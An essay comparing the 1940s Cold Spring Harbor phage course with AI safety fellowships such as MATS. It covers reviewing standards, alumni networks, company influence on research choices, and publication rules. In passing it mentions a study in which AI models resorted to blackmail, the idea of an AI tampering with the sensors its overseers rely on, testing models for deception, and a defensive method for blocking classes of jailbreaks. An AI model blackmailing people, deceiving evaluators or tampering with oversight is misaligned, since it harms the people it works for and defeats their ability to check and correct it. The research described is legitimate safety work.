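When a programme has no common standard, its finished projects tend to leave out different things. For example, only four of the 11 model-organism projects that Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed had fully reported a test of general knowledge. A reader can't tell whether the other seven teams found no damage or did not look carefully. A phage student who reported a yield without the number of phages added per bacterium would have left a similar gap, but everyone else in the class would have known to ask for that number.

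Broad claims can be another sign of weak standards, especially when the qualification appears only in a reply to a critic. Standards may also be weak if nearly all of a cohort's mentors rate their fellows highly while outside reviewers reject much of the work, although reviewers make mistakes too and some good projects do not suit a conference.

A programme could also measure the problem directly by dividing 120 final reports into 40 sets of three and asking two mentors from other streams to rank each set separately. At an hour per report, each of the 80 mentors would spend three hours, and the exercise would produce 120 comparisons, more than the 85 used for the human figure in TASTE. Each pair of mentors could then discuss their rankings, as Baig's researchers did, and note whether they had disagreed about the evidence or the importance of the problem.

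If the mentors agree on 80% or 90% of the comparisons, the programme already has a common standard, even if nobody has written it down. If they agree on about half, an employer who reads one mentor's reference mostly learns what that mentor likes.

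## Keeping participants in contact after the programme

Phage researchers had years to learn how far to trust one another's judgement, because many of them spent their summers in the same place. Delbrück returned to Cold Spring Harbor nearly every year after 1941, often with Luria, Hershey, Doermann or Adams. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), the exchange of ideas mattered even more to them than their research there. Three weeks of teaching could bring a newcomer into this circle but was not enough to keep them in it.

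### The rest of the summer

Several students in each of the first three classes stayed on after the course to do small projects. In 1947 Leo Szilard and Aaron Novick, both physicists from Chicago, studied how related phages exchange hereditary material, a question Delbrück had raised the summer before.

Szilard and Novick infected bacteria with both ordinary T2 and a mutant of T4 whose trait, r, changes the look of its plaques. They examined the phages released by single bacteria and found, besides the two original types, T2 with the r trait and T4 without it. They wanted to know whether the phages had swapped the trait, with each T2 that gained it taking it from a T4 that lost it. If so, a bacterium that released many of one new type should also release many of the other. According to the Long Island Biological Association, their preliminary experiments could not settle the question.

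Newcomers have a good reason to stay in touch when they have an unfinished experiment on a question that senior people are also working on. Novick returned three years later to describe the chemostat, an apparatus he and Szilard had designed to keep bacteria growing indefinitely at a chosen rate.

The laboratory was also a practical place for a family to spend the summer, with cottages, a dining hall and a nature course for children. The children's class list for 1950 includes the surnames Hotchkiss, Bryson, Gots and Grossowicz, which match those of scientists taking or teaching courses that summer. One of these scientists, N. Grossowicz, had come from Jerusalem.

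In 1950 the laboratory added a second three-week course, on bacterial genetics. Three of its twelve students had just taken the phage course (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1950), and Gordon Lark, the teenager whom Szilard had sent to the phage course, was also among the twelve. In 1951, seven names appear on the lists for both courses. The phage course began on 25 June that year, the genetics course started four days after it ended, and a meeting of phage researchers closed on 22 August. Someone who attended all three and stayed in between spent over eight weeks among many of the same people, nearly as long as a MATS fellowship.

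### Students who came back to teach

Mark Adams went from student to teacher of the phage course in a year, and by 1951 he was its only instructor. According to the introduction to his book on phages, he taught the course every summer but two after the one in which he took it. He also published a review of phage methods in 1950, later reprinted at the back of the book, so people who never met him could learn the techniques.

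Adams made it possible for Delbrück to stop teaching the phage course. In the early 1950s Delbrück became interested in how organisms sense their surroundings and began to study a fungus that grows towards light. If the course had depended on him, it would probably have ended then or become a course on fungi. Instead, it continued for another two decades.

Several other students reappear at Cold Spring Harbor in later years, in a variety of roles.

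| Student | Took the phage course | Later role at Cold Spring Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Rollin Hotchkiss | 1945 | Lectured to the phage students and gave a demonstration in the genetics course, 1950 |
| Vernon Bryson | 1946 | Taught the genetics course, 1950 and 1951 |
| Seymour Cohen | 1946 | Lectured to the phage students, 1950; spoke at the phage meetings of 1950 and 1951 |
| Niccolò Visconti | 1950 | Taught the genetics course and spoke at the phage meeting, 1951 |
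| Maurice Fox | 1951 | Trustee of the laboratory for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 1969 |
| Samson Gross | 1951 | Trustee for Duke University, 1968 and 1969 |

Bryson was already on the laboratory's staff when he took the course, so his return took no effort. The table also leaves out everyone who went home and took up something else, but it shows how many kinds of work a former student could do for the next class. Fox and Gross also helped connect the laboratory with its funders. Twelve sponsoring universities and institutes, including theirs, gave it $42,000 in 1969.

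Visconti progressed fastest. He arrived from Milan in 1950 with a medical degree, took both courses, and by the following August was presenting a mathematical theory with Delbrück.

### The phage meetings

Delbrück also organised meetings for people who already worked on phages. Eight people came to the first, in Nashville in 1947. After two more there, he moved the meeting to Cold Spring Harbor in August 1950, when several phage workers would already be in the area. About 35 people attended, and roughly half had travelled some distance for it. They met morning, afternoon and evening for two days.

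The first evening ended with a square dance. On the second, over beer and pizza, the participants held a mock trial of Delbrück for spitting into his cultures. The judge was Robert Loevinger, a physicist who had taken the course that summer. The jury found Delbrück guilty, and the court sentenced him to twenty years' hard labour at the "California Penitentiary of Technology". A newcomer who has judged the founder in a mock trial will probably find it easier to contradict him in a seminar.

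James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was at that meeting and became the laboratory's director in 1968. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968*, he wrote that he had been coming for twenty years and that the community was small enough for most differences of age and rank to disappear. Nearly everyone lived on site, and the most junior student could expect the same food and housing as the most distinguished guest. Watson was trying to raise money for the laboratory, but the trial suggests that the atmosphere he described was real.

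The meetings were scientifically productive because people came back with new results on the same problems. The exchange of traits that Delbrück reported in 1946, and that Szilard and Novick tried to analyse in 1947, was still a main subject in 1950. By then Doermann had developed his 1946 method of breaking bacteria open early into a precise measurement. He found that phages with a new combination of traits were present as soon as a bacterium contained any finished phages, and that their share grew by a factor of about 1.5 before the bacterium burst.

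In 1951 Visconti and Delbrück proposed that phages inside a bacterium mate several times over. When three different phages infect a bacterium, some of the offspring carry traits from all three, which a single mating between two phages cannot produce. Repeated mating would also explain why Doermann's proportion kept rising. Four groups had worked on the question over five years, and Visconti, who helped to answer it, had been a student on the phage course the summer before.

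Scientists could also compare independent results at the meetings. In 1951, Lloyd Kozloff described his attempts to trace material from infecting phages into their offspring. He then summarised a report on the same subject from Watson and Ole Maaløe, who were absent. Both teams had found that some of the parents' phosphorus reaches the next generation.

In an interview quoted in *Phage Takes*, Delbrück called the phage group "a group only in the sense that we all communicated with each other". Newsletters helped later phage researchers keep in contact. In the 1990s, those interested in T4 had a printed one, *T4 News*, which became the model for another on phage ecology.

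### How the network grew

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group as a case of how a specialty forms and connected it with the origins of molecular biology. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, network accounts of research communities usually distinguish four stages, starting with a rather vague grouping, followed by a network of researchers who communicate with one another. The eight people in Nashville look like the first stage, and the 35 at Cold Spring Harbor like the second.

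The programmes of the two meetings give a rough idea of how that second stage worked. Twelve people presented results in 1950 and fourteen in 1951, counting Visconti and Delbrück separately. Half of the 1951 speakers had also presented the year before.

At least four of the twelve speakers in 1950 had taken the phage course: Adams, Cohen, Novick and Joe Bertani, Lark's partner on it. In 1951 at least five of the fourteen had: Adams, Cohen, Bertani, Visconti and the chemist Guy Barry. Others may have taken it in 1948 or 1949. On these figures, about a third of the speakers had taken the course, which is a lot for three weeks a year, but most of them joined the network another way.

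The joint work recorded in these years also provides little evidence that classmates become collaborators. Szilard and Novick were both already in Chicago when they took the course. Cohen and Catherine Fowler, who studied interrupted infections together in 1946, came from the same department. Visconti collaborated with Delbrück. The course seems to have connected students mainly with the older members of the group, and the meetings then gave them repeated chances to get to know everyone else.

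By the late 1960s the network had become too big for its meeting place. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1969* (1969), Watson recalled that molecular biologists had until recently thought of themselves as a small group that included most of their best friends. He now estimated that there were over 2,500 worldwide. Just over 800 people had visited the laboratory that summer, so up to a third of the field may have spent at least a few hours there.

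Until a few years earlier, the phage meeting had drawn fewer than 100 people. It now filled the 280-seat lecture hall, even though the organisers had extended it to a week and split it into two parts, one on phages that lie dormant in bacteria and one on phages that burst them. The laboratory's annual symposium had room for just over 300. Watson advertised it less to avoid turning away another 300 or 400 people, and most places went to the speakers and to scientists they suggested. This kept the conversation good for those who attended, but it made an introduction from somebody like Szilard even more important for outsiders.

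His longer-term answer was to hold more meetings on narrower subjects, beginning with tumour viruses and one well-studied set of bacterial genes. This was sensible and probably unavoidable, but it meant two people could both be regulars at Cold Spring Harbor and never meet.

### What the fellowships do

MATS fellows share offices and housing during the twelve-week main phase, so they see as much of one another in that time as the phage students did. Many then stay in the programme for an extension of 6 to 12 months. If three-quarters of a cohort of 120 applied for the extension and MATS accepted 80% of the applicants, 72 fellows would stay.

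The extension has the same purpose as the phage students' summer projects but lasts far longer. It may also connect cohorts. If MATS keeps to three cohorts a year, a fellow who finishes the main phase in April 2027 and receives a 12-month extension will still be in the programme when the next three arrive. Whether she meets the new fellows depends on where she works. If her desk is near theirs, she can warn them about a dataset that wasted a month of her time. If she works from another city with the same mentor as before, she mostly strengthens that existing relationship.

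Some alumni return as mentors, as Adams did. Marius Hobbhahn is a MATS alumnus, a MATS mentor and the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS.

Hobbhahn knows better than anyone how he came to start Apollo, and his explanation is plausible. Founders have to pick partners for a risky job, and they learn more about people by working near them for three months than by interviewing them. But he cannot know what he would have done without the programme, and he is still connected to it as a mentor. Fellows whose plans for an organisation failed are also less likely to be asked for a testimonial. I would take his statement as good evidence that MATS can lead to a new organisation, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

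An organisation like Apollo can keep people in contact more reliably than an alumni list, because its staff work on related problems every day and can recruit from later cohorts. The phage group had less need to found new organisations, because its members could set up phage laboratories inside the universities that already employed them.

### What lasts

Adams taught whole classes, but an alumnus who mentors for MATS reaches only the fellows in one stream. A fellowship could ask each returning mentor to teach one session to the whole cohort, preferably about a project that went wrong.

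Staying in contact is easier for fellows than it was for phage workers. Phage workers were scattered across Nashville, St. Louis, Philadelphia and other cities, and many saw one another only on a yearly trip to Long Island. Fellows can write to each other every day, and those who stay in Berkeley or London may share an office for years. They need meetings more to find out what the others have learned than to stay friends.

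Participants find it harder to stay in contact when they don't share an object of study. Adams worked on phage T5 in 1946 and was still presenting results on it and its relatives in 1951, to people who used the same bacteria. A MATS alumnus who works on interpretability and another who works on biosecurity have less reason to follow each other's results for five years, however well they get on.

A yearly meeting for alumni of all cohorts would therefore work best around a few narrow subjects, such as methods for finding hidden behaviour in models. At $1,000 a person for travel and lodging, a meeting of 120 alumni would cost $120,000, or about 5% of the stipends for one cohort. The organisers could ask each speaker to begin by reporting what had happened to the result they presented last time. They could also reserve half the talks for people who had not spoken the year before. The phage group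 reached that proportion in 1951, apparently without planning to.

Depending on one place is also risky. When John Cairns took over Cold Spring Harbor in 1963, it was badly in debt, most of its buildings were in disrepair, and many outsiders expected it to close. The phage meeting kept going, but a programme whose alumni meet only in its rented office should have some idea where they would meet if the funding stopped.

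### Signs that a network is fading

The balance between returning and new speakers is useful to track. The network is ageing if the same dozen people give the talks every year, but if nobody returns, the meeting is probably just a conference. Similarly, if nearly all the returning mentors come from the first few cohorts, later fellows may have found less reason to stay.

Susman wrote a remembrance for the phage course's fiftieth anniversary, and Johnston reported on a two-day symposium for its sixtieth. Reunions are weaker evidence of continuing research ties than they seem, because former colleagues can enjoy an anniversary long after they have stopped reading each other's papers.

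A writer for LabLit arrived at Cold Spring Harbor as the 59th annual phage meeting, by then officially a symposium on bacterial genetics, was ending. Over evening drinks, the writer could easily distinguish two groups: young scientists, many at their first meeting there, and Delbrück's white-haired contemporaries and disciples. The original network had become a group of old friends, but the meeting it started was still attracting newcomers.

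### Whether fellows from different streams work together

No fellowship appears to have published a count of how often fellows from different streams go on to work together, and MATS's alumni survey does not provide one. A programme could get this count from its alumni's papers.

The organisers would count pairs of fellows from the same cohort who published together on work they began after the programme, excluding papers co-written with a former mentor. The result needs careful reading because nearly all possible pairs come from different streams. In a cohort of 120 with 40 streams of three, only 120 of the 7,140 pairs share a stream.

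Suppose that 30 pairs later publish together and 20 of those come from different streams. The programme could truthfully announce that two-thirds of its collaborations were between streams. But 8.3% of pairs within streams (10 of 120) would have collaborated, compared with 0.3% of pairs from different streams (20 of 7,020). Sharing a stream would have made a pair about 29 times as likely to work together, and the shared office would have done much less to encourage collaboration between streams than the announcement suggested.

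Some of that difference would come from shared interests, since people choose a stream for its subject. A fairer test would take pairs of fellows who work on the same subject and compare those from different streams of one cohort with those from different cohorts. If the pairs from one cohort collaborate no more often than the others, bringing the fellows together at the same time has probably made little difference to whom they work with.

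## Commercial employers and the choice of problems

Former classmates find it easier to keep working together when their employers want them to study related problems. Phage students mostly returned to universities and research institutes, which sold no products that depended on phages. Many alignment fellows take jobs at the companies whose models they study, and some critics believe that having or wanting these jobs affects which problems the field takes on.

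### Where the phage students worked

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1949) reported 61 students in the phage course's first five years, of whom 35 were researchers with doctorates. Each year's list of students included their employers or sponsors.

| Employer or sponsor | Students, 1945 to 1949 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and medical schools | 32 | 52% |
| Research institutes | 18 | 30% |
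| Government bodies | 6 | 10% |
| Rockefeller Foundation (fellowships) | 3 | 5% |
| Hospitals | 2 | 3% |
| Companies | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the 18 people from research institutes already worked at Cold Spring Harbor. The government group included two people from a naval medical institute and two from Argonne National Laboratory, a centre for atomic research.

The phage course's student lists for 1951 and 1953 include no company employees either. These give only students' employers at the time of the course, so some students may have moved into industry later. But drug companies did know about the laboratory, since Lederle Laboratories and Pfizer each had an employee on its 1953 course in bacterial genetics (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1954). In 1951, that course had taught students to isolate bacteria that resist antibiotics (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1951). Both companies sold antibiotics,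 so they had much more reason to learn about resistance than about how phages exchange traits.

Phage researchers still needed money, but some of their funders gave them a lot of freedom to choose their problems. Edwin Lennox of the University of Illinois held a fellowship from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity. He spent the summer of 1953 on two projects with no direct use against polio, one on a very small phage called phi-X-174 and the other on how visible light protects bacteria from ultraviolet.

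### A company's money at the laboratory

The laboratory did take money from industry for its own research. In July 1946, according to the Long Island Biological Association (1946), Demerec proposed a basic study of which microbes could make antibiotics, to be funded by the company Schenley Laboratories. The board discussed the idea at length and asked him to find out more. In October its executive committee approved the agreement, on condition that Demerec and Schenley's director first agreed on what certain provisions meant.

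Albert Kelner, who took the phage course in 1947, worked on the project with two colleagues. They irradiated microbes that made little or no antibiotic and looked for mutants that made more. They tested 78,590 strains of *E. coli* without success, then found active mutants in six of seven species of actinomycetes, a group of bacteria common in soil.

They also found, unexpectedly, that the mutation rate in actinomycetes rose with the X-ray dose only up to about 200,000 roentgens and then levelled off. Demerec called this the first such case in a large number of studies, and nobody knew the reason. Kelner's team had three possible explanations but reported that they could not pursue the question because it was secondary to the work on antibiotics.

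In the same annual report of the Long Island Biological Association, Demerec wrote that the laboratory was fully free to pursue its funded research within the programmes it had proposed. He was probably right. Schenley did not have to forbid anything, because the researchers had already agreed what the money was for. That agreement was enough to make them drop an interesting question, although the laboratory had written the proposal itself.

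Competition for trained people was also a problem in 1947. The laboratory had a government grant to revive its radiation chemistry research, but it postponed the project because biochemists were in such demand that it could not attract good enough ones. The phage course avoided this difficulty because most of its students already had posts elsewhere and Delbrück and Adams were not trying to hire them.

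### Where alignment fellows go

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The same share of everyone who has taken part would be more than 70 people. The company says it has also supported many others in doing safety work elsewhere.

Anthropic funds the fellows, provides their mentors, proposes the projects and then hires some of the fellows. A fellow who wants a job there therefore has a good reason to choose the project that a future manager would like best, even if nobody at the company applies any pressure.

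MATS is more independent. The funders it named in late 2024 were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), DALHAP Investments, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors, Craig Falls, the Foresight Institute and donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund. None of these is an AI company. But many of its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and mentors have more say than funders in what a fellow does each week.

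Early MATS alumni mostly stayed in alignment. Of the 72 who answered a survey in 2024, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one reported working on AI capabilities, or making models able to do more. Two others gave the same answer too late to be counted. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Another worked on both pretraining and alignment there, and the third worked with safety start-ups at an incubator.

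Including late responses, 3 of 74 people (4%) said they worked on capabilities. The true share may have been higher, because more than half of the alumni did not respond, and those who had left alignment had less reason to reply. AI companies have also grown a great deal since 2024.

Money is probably not the main attraction for most fellows, since 30% of those alumni would have attended MATS without a stipend. Some had found independent research hard to sustain. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found living on short-term grants too stressful. A third person was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic's team on model organisms, hoping to influence the company's policies and gain experience with the most capable models, and also mentioned savings.

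### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth criticized the direction of alignment research in *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth assumes that these researchers are looking in the wrong place, referring readers to other posts for the argument, and tries to explain how this happened.

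Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who both enter MATS or a similar program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its developers can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she isn't making progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but funders can see his results and can't easily measure their importance.

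This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and have a 10% chance of a tangible result, while 50 choose easy ones and have a 70% chance. If only those with results get another grant or a job, 5 people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50% to 12.5%. After a second round at the same odds, it would be about 2%, even if every funder wanted the hard problems solved.

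Company hiring is a special case of the same process. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker tells him that alignment is incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that might sometimes allow racing. The executive adopts the second view, which becomes even more favorable to racing as it spreads through the company. Researchers who hold the first view are then less likely to apply or fit in.

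Individuals also turn away from hard problems before anyone has judged their work, which selection doesn't explain. Wentworth thinks they flinch, and illustrates this with his third character, Carol. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors. She can't see where to start, so she returns to something easier and justifies it afterwards. She might say that an easier version will still help a little, or that she is only trying to align near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

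He would recruit different people. He blames university effective altruism clubs for supplying mostly ordinary science undergraduates, and thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree. He has tried to train people himself and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

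The phage group is an encouraging precedent for part of this plan. It took in many physicists, including Szilard, Novick and Seymour Benzer, a Purdue physicist who took the course in 1948 (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1948). But the physicists succeeded by working on an easier version of their problem. Delbrück chose phages because the experiments were simple. By Wentworth's standard, he might have seemed to be avoiding the hard question. Yet a phage has to copy its genes just as a fly does, so an easy experiment could still provide evidence about that question.

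Alignment researchers should therefore ask what an easy problem has in common with the hard one. Wentworth accepts that, on his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. A fellow who studies deception in today's models has to explain why the findings would still apply to a system much better at deceiving its overseers. If the fellow can say only that the experiment was feasible in twelve weeks, Wentworth's criticism is fair.

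His argument is weaker as a criticism of companies in particular. Alice could lose a charity's grant for the same reason she might fail to get a job at Anthropic. Phage researchers also had to publish, though no company was hiring them. But a university department could keep paying a professor through several bad years, whereas a fellow has to find the next position within months.

### Ngo's account of reasoning inside companies

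Richard Ngo, who worked on DeepMind's safety team and joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI and that their employers' incentives affected how they justified doing so.

Ngo writes that for years the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. To decide whether a project serves that plan, a researcher has to guess what would happen if the project didn't exist. Someone else might build the same thing a year later, or more carelessly, or not at all. Many such guesses are defensible, so researchers with a salary, status and colleagues at stake can easily settle on one that lets them continue. Others might have corrected them, but Ngo thinks the community was too afraid of criticising powerful people in public.

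His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Several alignment researchers described it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also made language models much more useful as products. OpenAI found that its evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a conventionally fine-tuned model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI also built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and its leader argued that models which look things up would be more honest. That argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI.

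Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversation instead. Ngo considers the comparison of the two models strong evidence against this. Beth Barnes, another researcher, has pointed out that the smaller model had learned from the preferences of the same kind of evaluators who later judged it, which probably exaggerated its advantage. Ngo accepts that she may be right but does not think this changes much.

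He also criticises a common argument that faster progress now uses up the easy improvements and so makes later progress less sudden. Different people made this case for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and each assumed that something else would hold progress back. If they all succeed, little will remain to slow it.

Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted strongly against a post criticising AI companies, apparently because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This admission makes his account more believable because it concerns his own conduct, but much of the rest depends on guesses about motives. His evidence that alignment work produced valuable products is considerably better than his evidence that the people doing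 it deceived themselves. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world overall.

A researcher from ACS, a small group that studies agents made up of other agents, replied that staying independent has drawbacks. In early 2023 the group had ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to write them up. Nobody gave it credit for that, and it had trouble retaining people and getting funding. Wentworth answered that he could very likely earn ten times his income in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. The ACS researcher doubted that most people could keep turning down such jobs for long, and expected their beliefs to change gradually until the better-paid job seemed harmless or even helpful, without their ever knowingly deciding to do harm for money.

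Fellowships also carry this risk. A mentor who has come to believe that a company's plans are good for safety will sincerely pass that belief on, and a newcomer with three months in the field will find it hard to question.

### What fellows can change from inside

The reply to Wentworth and Ngo is that the companies have the most capable models, most of the computing power and the final say on whether to release a system. An outside researcher can invent a safeguard, but only a company's staff can put it into use.

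One Anthropic fellow's project is a good test of this. People who want dangerous help from a model look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to ignore its safeguards. Developers cannot predict every jailbreak, and if they block them one at a time, they are always behind. The fellow developed a way for them to quickly block whole classes of similar attacks after seeing only a handful. Anthropic describes the work as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it requires for models that might seriously help someone trying to make weapons of mass destruction.

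The company sees new attacks first, which gives it the fresh examples such a system needs, and it had staff who could run the method on a model that many people were using. A fellow at a university could have had the same idea, but the Anthropic fellow's experiment could reach everyday use much more directly. However, the claim that the method is important comes only from Anthropic, which does not say how many attacks the method has stopped or whether its own staff would have developed something similar without the fellow.

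Wentworth could accept all of this and still object that the method stops people from misusing a present-day model but would not show whether a more capable system shared their goals. Ngo's objection still applies too, because better safeguards make a company more willing to release a more capable model. Whether that is good depends on what its competitors would have released instead, and Ngo distrusts guesses of that kind.

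Other fellows' projects suggest that company mentors do not just favour work that makes the company look good. The study in which models resorted to blackmail included Anthropic's own models. Another group released a free tool that researchers anywhere can use to trace the steps by which a supported language model reaches an answer.

People who have worked at a company may also have more influence after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and became well known for warning about the risks of AI. The ACS researcher argued that people listened to Kokotajlo largely because he had worked there, and that an equally honest person who had refused to join would have struggled to be noticed. If so, a field in which everyone stayed out of the companies would lose some of its most credible critics. But only people who are still willing to resign can gain this influence, and Ngo's account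 gives some reason to think that willingness fades.

### Choices for an organiser

The simplest step is to mix mentors from inside and outside AI companies. A programme could limit the share of its streams led by company staff, but it might lose some of its best teachers. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that the mentors alumni valued most had more experience and more time, and they included several safety researchers at the large companies. Giving every fellow with a company mentor a second adviser from outside the companies would have a smaller downside. If 60 fellows in a cohort of 120 needed one, hour-long meetings every two weeks for twelve weeks would take 360 hours. The adviser's main job would be to ask, early on, whether the project would still matter if no company ever adopted it.

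Paying for independent work addresses Wentworth's selection problem more directly. At MATS's current rate, a year's stipend is $76,800, so ten fellows would cost $768,000, excluding computing. That is about a third of the stipends for a whole cohort. The money would help only if the programme judged these fellows differently from the others. Alice should be able to renew her funding with a clear account of what she tried and why it failed, which would also save the next researcher like her several months. Someone who understands the problem would have to read the account, because the programme might otherwise support people who are simply stuck.

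Independent organisations can offer longer careers than grants can. Early MATS alumni founded at least four, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, and these organisations give later fellows somewhere to work besides the large companies. Organisers who want alumni to keep founding them could set aside money for salaries in a new group's first year, when it has no results to show a funder.

Limits on recruiting are harder to justify. Forbidding job offers until some months after a programme ends would give fellows time to consider other work, but the delay would hurt those without savings most, and employers could evade the rule by making informal promises. A ban on recruiting during the main phase is more reasonable, because it lets fellows choose and finish a project without an offer depending on it. The programme could also invite universities, government institutes and small nonprofits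 to the same careers event as the companies.

Fellows who take company jobs could follow Ngo's recommendation to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Before starting, a fellow could write down what the company would have to do to make them leave and give a copy to two friends from the cohort who work elsewhere. Nobody could enforce this, but the fellow would find it harder to change their mind without noticing.

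An organiser who accepts company money should follow Demerec and write the research programme before asking the company to pay for it. Kelner's unexplained X-ray result suggests also reserving perhaps a tenth of the budget for questions that come up along the way and are unrelated to what the sponsor wanted.

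## What participants may share

Delbrück wanted phage researchers to share even their unfinished work. He told the historian Horace Judson that "the first principle had to be openness", and that members of the group should not care who got credit for finding something first. The remark comes from Judson's history of molecular biology, *The Eighth Day of Creation* (1979). Abedon (2000), in *Bacteriophage Ecology Group (BEG) News, Volume 4, April 1, 2000 Issue*, traces it to page 42 of the 1996 edition. Delbrück said he had copied the principle from the circle around the physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Sponsors and employers can also affect what researchers tell one another.

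He was writing about 30 years later, and a founder's memory isn't proof that everyone followed the rule. But openness depends on people caring less about priority, because anyone who describes an unfinished experiment gives others a chance to finish it first. Delbrück could take that risk because he already had a university post, but a fellow who has to find a job within months may need to be the first author of a paper.

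Phage workers also had little reason to keep secrets, since they had no product to protect and did not think their results were dangerous. In a 1946 lecture that Abedon quotes, Delbrück said they were not primarily interested in treating disease and called such motives "ulterior to our cause".

### Secret research at Cold Spring Harbor

During the first phage course, the same laboratory had two active contracts with the Chemical Warfare Service, the part of the US Army responsible for chemical and biological weapons. It had worked for the service since September 1942, mostly on aerosols, mists fine enough to breathe in. The army hoped to use them to treat injured lungs and kill germs in the air. Harold Abramson, the army doctor in charge of the programme, summarised the work for the Long Island Biological Association after the war, but still could not name the bacteria and viruses that had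 worried the army.

The laboratory set aside one building for this work all year, and the summer researchers used the others. A Columbia University group with its own guards had also occupied four buildings to develop anti-submarine equipment. It left in February 1945, and that summer Martha Baylor and her colleagues tested their electron microscope in one of the buildings.

Some people did both open and secret research. Demerec helped invent a way for the army to measure the droplets in a mist, and Vernon Bryson worked on aerosols in 1945 and took the phage course in 1946. Secrecy covered particular projects, so the laboratory could still run an open course.

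In July 1944 Bryson and two colleagues published a short note on one result of the aerosol work, a way to give patients penicillin as a mist. By the spring of 1946 Abramson could list ten papers on the method by other researchers, and the Mayo Clinic was using it routinely before lung operations. The laboratory had also designed a nozzle that made large amounts of mist at low pressure. At least three secret installations asked for it, but Abramson never fully found out how they used it, so the laboratory probably had little chance to learn from their experience.

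The comparison exaggerates the effect of secrecy, because many doctors were already eager to find new uses for penicillin. Abramson knew of no other open publication from the war work besides the note, and he explained that the staff had been busy with urgent army requests.

### What fellows may publish

When Anthropic started its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. In a later call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. Its current figure is over 65%, but that includes only published work.

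The lower figure could arise without any fall in fellows' productivity, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Suppose that 80% of fellows who have had enough time to publish have done so, and that none of the others have. An overall rate of 65% would then mean that about 81% of fellows (0.65 ÷ 0.80) have had enough time. Of 200 fellows, the other 38 or so would all be recent, which is plausible for a programme that runs several cohorts a year.

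Anthropic does not explain what happened to the remaining third, roughly 70 people. Some are probably still writing, and others may have found nothing worth reporting or left early. There is no public evidence that the company withheld any of their work, but these figures would not show it if it had. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting how many projects are unfinished, unsuccessful, abandoned or withheld.

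OpenAI also runs a fellowship and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or a dataset.

MATS requires less. Its general terms require fellows to write a research plan midway through the programme and to present at the symposium, which people from the wider AI safety community attend. MATS formerly told applicants that a project "may result in a paper submission or blog post". It does not appear to publish a general rule on confidentiality or who owns the results, so fellows depend on the terms of their own stream. MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll* describes a stream with OpenAI mentors in which doctoral students may work on a paper for their thesis, which would be difficult if they had to keep the results secret.

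The biosecurity track has stricter rules. MATS expects all its fellows to follow a framework for publication and disclosure, which they work through with their mentors early in the programme.

### Results that could help an attacker

One biosecurity stream works with Fourth Eon, which develops screening for synthetic DNA orders. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but this may miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm. Fourth Eon therefore wants to predict what a sequence does. A fellow who tests such a system may find dangerous sequences it misses, and publishing them would help someone get past the screening.

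Fellows in Gary Abel's MATS stream must sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and a review for possible misuse before publication, according to MATS's *Gary Abel*. They may still talk publicly about the fellowship and their project. A later version of *Gary Abel* omits the agreement, but MATS's description of the whole track still includes it, so applicants should ask which terms apply.

Fourth Eon uses the agreement to let people work together freely on sensitive material. Confidentiality can therefore increase sharing within a stream, because a mentor can show fellows material they would otherwise withhold. Fellows in other streams can hear what the project is about but may be unable to check the evidence. Outsiders could repeat the method on harmless sequences, but not on the dangerous ones that matter most. Next year's fellows can start from the full results only if they accept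 similar terms and Fourth Eon still offers a stream.

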